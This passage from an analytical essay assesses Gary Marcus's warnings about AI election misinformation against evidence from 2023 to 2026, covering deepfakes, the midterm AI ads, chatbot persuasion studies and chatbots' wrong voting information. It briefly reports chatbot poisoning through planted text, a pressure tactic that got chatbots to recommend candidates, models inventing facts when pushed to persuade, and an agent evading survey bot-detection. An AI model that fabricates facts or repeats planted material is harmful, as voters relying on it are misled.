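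In April 2023, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution had similarly doubted that AI would make 2024 look very different. He told Kahn that video deepfakes were not yet good enough to play a big role that year, though they might be by 2028. He did fear a voice clone of a candidate saying something scandalous in a private meeting, which the people present would deny but could not easily disprove. Less than six months later, the Slovak recording took almost exactly this form.

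Oren Etzioni, who predicted a "tsunami", told Fortune that voters might see fakes of Biden being rushed to hospital or of bombings that never happened. Tech Policy Press' *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* found instead that many of the year's most influential images showed real events, such as the attempt to assassinate Trump.

Meserole's forecast was clearly the better one, and so was his reasoning. He asked how much AI would add to existing misinformation, while Etzioni, like Marcus, reasoned mainly from what the tools could produce. Simon and Altay also took a public position before the US vote, publishing *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown* (2024) with Keegan McBride eight weeks beforehand.

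### Effects too small to see, and harms that warnings may have prevented

CETaS found no evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected the British or European results, but an effect could have gone undetected. Simon and Altay concede this, as they believe the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" but "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence". They argue that if fakes had swayed voters in large numbers, researchers would have seen gaps between polls and results. That test is weak, because Slovakia had such a gap and it didn't show whether fakes had swayed voters.

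Small effects could still decide a close race. If five million people vote, a fake reaches 2% of them, and 1% of those who see it switch from one candidate to the other, those 1,000 voters would shift the margin by 2,000 votes. That would not change the result of most elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. The argument is sound, but it also applies to other small influences, such as rain on polling day or a candidate's gaffe. It is a reason to guard against fakes, but not evidence that they changed a particular result.

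Marcus could also say that warnings like his helped prevent the harm, and there is some support for this. In February 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. The New Republic reported that many of them also planned to restrict certain prompts, label AI content and watermark it. Meta's image generator refused many requests for pictures of candidates. Simon and Altay, who think the fears were exaggerated, accept that the fears may have done some good.

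Other protections were meanwhile getting weaker. Fortune reported that X, Meta and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies against hate and misinformation before 2024, and had laid off thousands of employees and contractors, including some content moderators. The safeguards on AI also did nothing to stop cheap fakes, which remained the easier option for anyone an image generator had refused. The safeguards may well have reduced the number of AI fakes, but nobody has measured by how much, and the critics who had predicted a small effect did not base that prediction on them.

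### Did people stop believing real evidence?

In the best-known American case of 2024, Trump falsely claimed in August that pictures of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally were AI-generated. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had taken their own photographs. According to the Atlantic Council, one viral argument was that the side of Harris's plane should have reflected the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

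This was an unusual form of the liar's dividend, because Trump was dismissing evidence of his opponent's popularity rather than of his own misconduct. In *The AI election nightmare is just beginning*, Goldman (2024) describes people questioning whether other crowds were real too, at the Democratic convention and at Trump's own rallies, and admits to scanning photographs for signs of AI. Marcus had predicted this kind of doubt, but Goldman's account doesn't show how many people Trump convinced.

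Surveys mostly measure worry. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy Yet* cites a global survey in which 72% of people worried about being fooled by deepfakes. Tech Policy Press cites another in which 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content. Neither survey measured whether people had stopped believing true reports. In a third survey, cited by Simon and Altay, four in five Americans were at least a little worried about AI's role in election misinformation, and those who followed more news about AI worried more. The coverage may have caused the worry, but worried people may also read more about AI.

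Experiments come closer to testing Marcus's claim. In a small German study, people who had seen deepfakes trusted all types of media less, even after the researchers told them which items were fake. Another study found limited evidence that politicians can benefit from dismissing a true story as false. Simon and Altay cite both studies but note that politicians made such denials long before AI, and that no systematic research has shown the "it's just AI" defence succeeding widely. They think its success depends more on whether people already trust the politician.

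They also cite an analysis of news experiments with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but when they made mistakes, they more often doubted true stories than believed false ones. If that is the more common mistake, a technology that gives people another reason to doubt could do damage without fooling anyone. The analysis does not show that AI has made the problem worse, and trust in news had been falling for years before ChatGPT. Still, Marcus's claim about trust has better support than his claim about election results, because at least one experiment and several real cases point in the direction he predicted, although nobody has shown a general collapse in trust.

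## How has Marcus responded, and what has happened since 2024?

Marcus reviewed his past predictions on Substack at New Year 2025, within two months of the US vote. He wrote that AI-generated misinformation had become "increasingly widespread, as I warned in December 2022", but conceded that its effects had so far "been less than I feared". He was still quite concerned and thought people should stay vigilant.

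That is a real concession, though it takes up only two sentences in a long list. Marcus took credit for predicting the spread of AI misinformation and backed down somewhat on its consequences, without mentioning elections. He also judged himself by the December 2022 essay, not by his firmer forecast of a 2024 "train wreck". He was harder on himself elsewhere in the review, writing that he had been "flat out wrong about investors" because he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round.

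Near the top of the review, Marcus scores seven predictions he had posted in March 2024, none of them about elections. He judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December. They concerned the number of models as capable as GPT-4, the absence of a much better one, price wars, the lack of any lasting advantage over competitors, chatbots' tendency to make things up, business adoption and profits. Critics dispute the score, but even a perfect score would not be evidence that he was right about misinformation.

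### The fake Macri video

Five months later, Marcus raised the alarm again in a May 2025 Substack post, *AI may have just influenced Argentina's election*. "The moment we have all feared may have finally come," he wrote. He said he was "not up on the details" and pressed for time, and most of the post was a letter from an Argentine reader, Luis. Luis said an AI-generated video of a former president endorsing a candidate had circulated on X and might have affected the race.

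The vote on Sunday 18 May was for the Buenos Aires city legislature. Mauricio Macri, president from 2015 to 2019, leads the right-wing PRO party. Its main candidate, Silvia Lospennato, was competing for conservative votes with Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman. In the video, a fake Macri said he had withdrawn Lospennato to stop Kirchnerism, the left-wing movement, from winning, and asked people to vote for Adorni. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls* describes a second fake, in which Lospennato herself seemed to withdraw.

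Luis dated the video to Friday, but Buenos Aires Times' *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025) puts it on Saturday night, hours before the polls opened and during a legal ban on campaigning. Macri denounced the video on social media, he and Lospennato held a press conference on Sunday morning, and several fact-checking organisations flagged it as false. Prosecutors asked X to delete it at once and to preserve the IP addresses of those involved. They named several large pro-Milei accounts, one of them run by a streamer who belonged to the government's communications team. Milei's party denied responsibility, and Milei called Macri a crybaby.

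Adorni came first with about 30% of the vote, just under three points ahead of the Peronist candidate, Leandro Santoro. Lospennato came third with about 16%. The video would account for Adorni's lead only if it won him roughly one in seven of the people who would otherwise have voted for Lospennato. That seems unlikely, since Macri spoke in a stiff and unnatural tone in the clip, according to the Buenos Aires Times. First place was also largely symbolic, because the city allocates seats in proportion to votes.

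None of this rules out a smaller effect. Both newspapers published their reports on polling day, too early to know whether any votes had changed, and Luis offered only a suspicion. Marcus was therefore right to say "may", but he announced a possible turning point based on one letter.

### Fakes about who is still in the race

The fake Macri could help Adorni just by making Lospennato's supporters believe she had withdrawn, even if it convinced no one that he was the better politician. The best evidence that fakes have little influence comes from experiments with campaign advertising, which show that voters rarely change sides. But a voter who would never change sides might still decide not to waste a vote on a candidate who seemed to have withdrawn.

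Someone used the same tactic in Ireland in October 2025. According to The Week's *Believe it when AI see it*, a doctored video on the eve of the presidential election showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won, though the video may have lost her some votes. ISD's *Irish presidential election 2025* also found misleading or derogatory AI images of candidates, and false claims meant to interfere with voting.

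*From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), written for CETaS, identifies three kinds of misuse in that year's elections: attempts to lower turnout, financial scams, and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. Some political parties made the problem worse, as did people who "poisoned" chatbots by planting false material for them to absorb and repeat. The scams are far from what Marcus described to the Senate, but the attempts to lower turnout are much closer.

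### From swaying votes to sowing chaos

*The (possibly) coming AI backlash and information warfare*, Marcus's latest known statement on the subject, dates from around New Year 2026, well before the US midterms. In it he quoted an essay he had written with Damon Beres for The Atlantic. They called disinformation a tremendous weapon, more for "its ability to sow chaos" than for its power to persuade. They feared that citizens would lose trust in much of what they read or see, and that false pretexts would start or worsen wars.

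The idea was already part of his "firehose of falsehood" argument in 2022, but he now stressed war and a general loss of trust, whereas in 2023 he had put the next election near the top of his immediate worries. This version fits the evidence from 2024 better, but it is harder to test because chaos has no official measure comparable to a vote count.

He had less to say about AI video as an electoral threat. When he discussed Sora, OpenAI's video generator, in the New Year 2025 review, he complained that it got physics wrong and predicted that it would continue to do so. But physics errors matter little in a fake video of a politician talking to a camera. After Sora's successor came out, The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* reported on an investigation that had found convincing fake footage easy to make. In 2017, even swapping a face in a video took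 hours and expertise.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI-generated adverts far more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. By early October 2026, Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had found almost 170 of them. Two weeks later, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that spending was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in that cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the adverts.

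Use of AI rose enormously, but it took the form of a fairly small number of videos that known political groups paid to show voters, rather than the flood of nearly free text that Marcus had described. The groups spent an average of about $470,000 per advert, on Franz and Ridout's figures. AI may have made the videos cheap to produce, but reaching voters was still expensive, as critics of the cost argument had predicted.

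Many of the adverts were not trying to fool anyone. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) contrasts the cartoonish videos for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, with a realistic one from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. Paxton's advert showed an AI-generated version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, delivering remarks that Talarico had really made, though Paxton's campaign had changed some of the wording and removed some of the context. Because the deepfake used largely true quotations, a fact-checker would find it awkward to rate.

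Talarico won, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, names him among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. The headline's conclusion is plausible, but the election results alone can't establish it. Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot, but their adverts could still have helped them a little. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the adverts.

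The adverts could have hurt the people who paid for them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Walker that left and right both distrust AI, and that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotations on their own. But Cailin O'Connor of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that viewers may keep a bad feeling about a politician even when they know a clip is synthetic. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology, so the midterms may be a poor guide to what experienced campaigns could do with it.

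A covert operation from the same autumn looks more like what Marcus originally warned about. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, who said that legitimate outlets were publishing the stories. Marcus had told Marketplace in 2023 to expect fake stories this polished. But almost 100 stories is not a flood, and the operatives still relied on other outlets to reach readers.

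The experts Walker interviewed held views close to Marcus's on trust. Nate Persily of Stanford worried more about the liar's dividend than about AI fooling people. Kreps added that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may assume that everything is fake until proven otherwise. These are informed expectations, not measurements. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* raises the opposite possibility, that a glut of AI content will make people value authentic material more.

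Chatbots will be little help to voters who are unsure whether a clip is real. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. They found that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had generated themselves.

Surveys that track trust in the news are also vulnerable to AI. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College built an AI agent that answers online questionnaires and got past 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect automated responses, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. If such agents become common, researchers may struggle to tell whether a drop in reported trust reflects people's views or automated responses.

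### Can a chatbot change a voter's mind?

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested persuasion through conversation. They are more relevant to Marcus's separate warning to the Senate about chatbots shaping opinion "clandestinely" than to his warning about a flood of fakes.

For the first study, published in Nature, researchers recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024. Each talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot also tried to persuade its candidate's supporters to vote and the other candidate's supporters not to. 404 Media reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. These are points on a 100-point scale of preference, not percentages of people who switched sides.

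The larger shift was about four times the effect of video adverts in 2016 and 2020, though those adverts had little effect. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants), the shifts reached 10 points in many cases. David Rand of Cornell, who worked on both studies, thinks Americans had already heard most of the arguments about two very well-known candidates, so they had less to learn from a chatbot.

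In the second, much larger study, published in Science, Rand's team had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The models were most persuasive when they gave as many facts as possible, but when the researchers pushed for still more, the models began to invent them. Rand does not think the invented facts made the models more persuasive. He thinks a model starts with accurate facts, runs out, and then "starts grasping at straws".

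This fits Marcus's account of a system that does not check whether its sentences are true. It fits less well with his focus on falsehood, because fact-checkers would have nothing to correct if a chatbot changed minds with accurate but one-sided facts.

These results are hard to extend to an election because the participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine. A campaign would have to find voters willing to do that, and those it most needs to convert are probably the least willing to chat with its bot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that people asked chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

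If chatbots had moved all of that 8% towards the same candidate by the full 3.9 points, the average shift across all adults would have been about 0.3 points. That could matter in a very close race, but it assumes that every popular chatbot was promoting the same side.

NPR tested five chatbots on the market with invented New York voters, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. All five at first refused to recommend candidates. When the tester claimed to be in a hurry or asked again, all but Google's Gemini produced lists for both the liberal and the conservative voter. The lists followed the preferences each voter had stated, so the chatbots were closer to matching voters with candidates than to persuading them.

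Marcus feared a slant that users don't notice, but a chatbot that argues for a named candidate has an obvious one. The two studies make his fear more credible by showing that conversation can shift political views, but they did not test whether a hidden slant would work as well.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

Chatbots can also mislead voters when nobody is trying to persuade them. Just before the midterms, McQue reported for NPR on a continuing test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). In October, about 14% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. According to Bot Mutiny, 5.9% of answers contained errors that could have led a voter to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

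Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers had used its developer interface for part of the test. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the web version and got similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

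Other tests produced very different figures. According to Bode and Groome, Kevin Greene of Princeton University found most answers on voting to be accurate 92 to 95% of the time, with lower accuracy in Spanish. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found error rates of up to 48% for basic information. Lepper (2026) reports that when the British think tank Demos tested AI tools on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, more than a third of the responses contained factual errors, including a wrong date for the election. The researchers asked different questions of different systems, so no single error rate describes them all.

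Senator Klobuchar had raised nearly the same problem at the 2023 hearing. Such errors are to be expected if language models are unreliable, as Marcus generally argues, but his election warnings were mainly about people who wanted to deceive.

The number of voters affected was probably modest. If each of the 8% of adults in the Pew survey had asked one question about voting logistics, and 5.9% of them had received a seriously misleading answer, that would be about one adult in 200. Many of them would have found the right information elsewhere.

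Deliberate deception could still reach voters through chatbots. NPR reported that campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to repeat. In the seven-chatbot test, the systems tended to rely on less trustworthy sources when researchers asked how candidates' opponents had criticized them. A chatbot with a search engine can go through far more text than a person can, so the quantity of planted text may matter more for chatbots than it did on social media. If so, Marcus's cost argument would be stronger for chatbots than it was for voters, but these tests did not measure how often planted text changes an answer.
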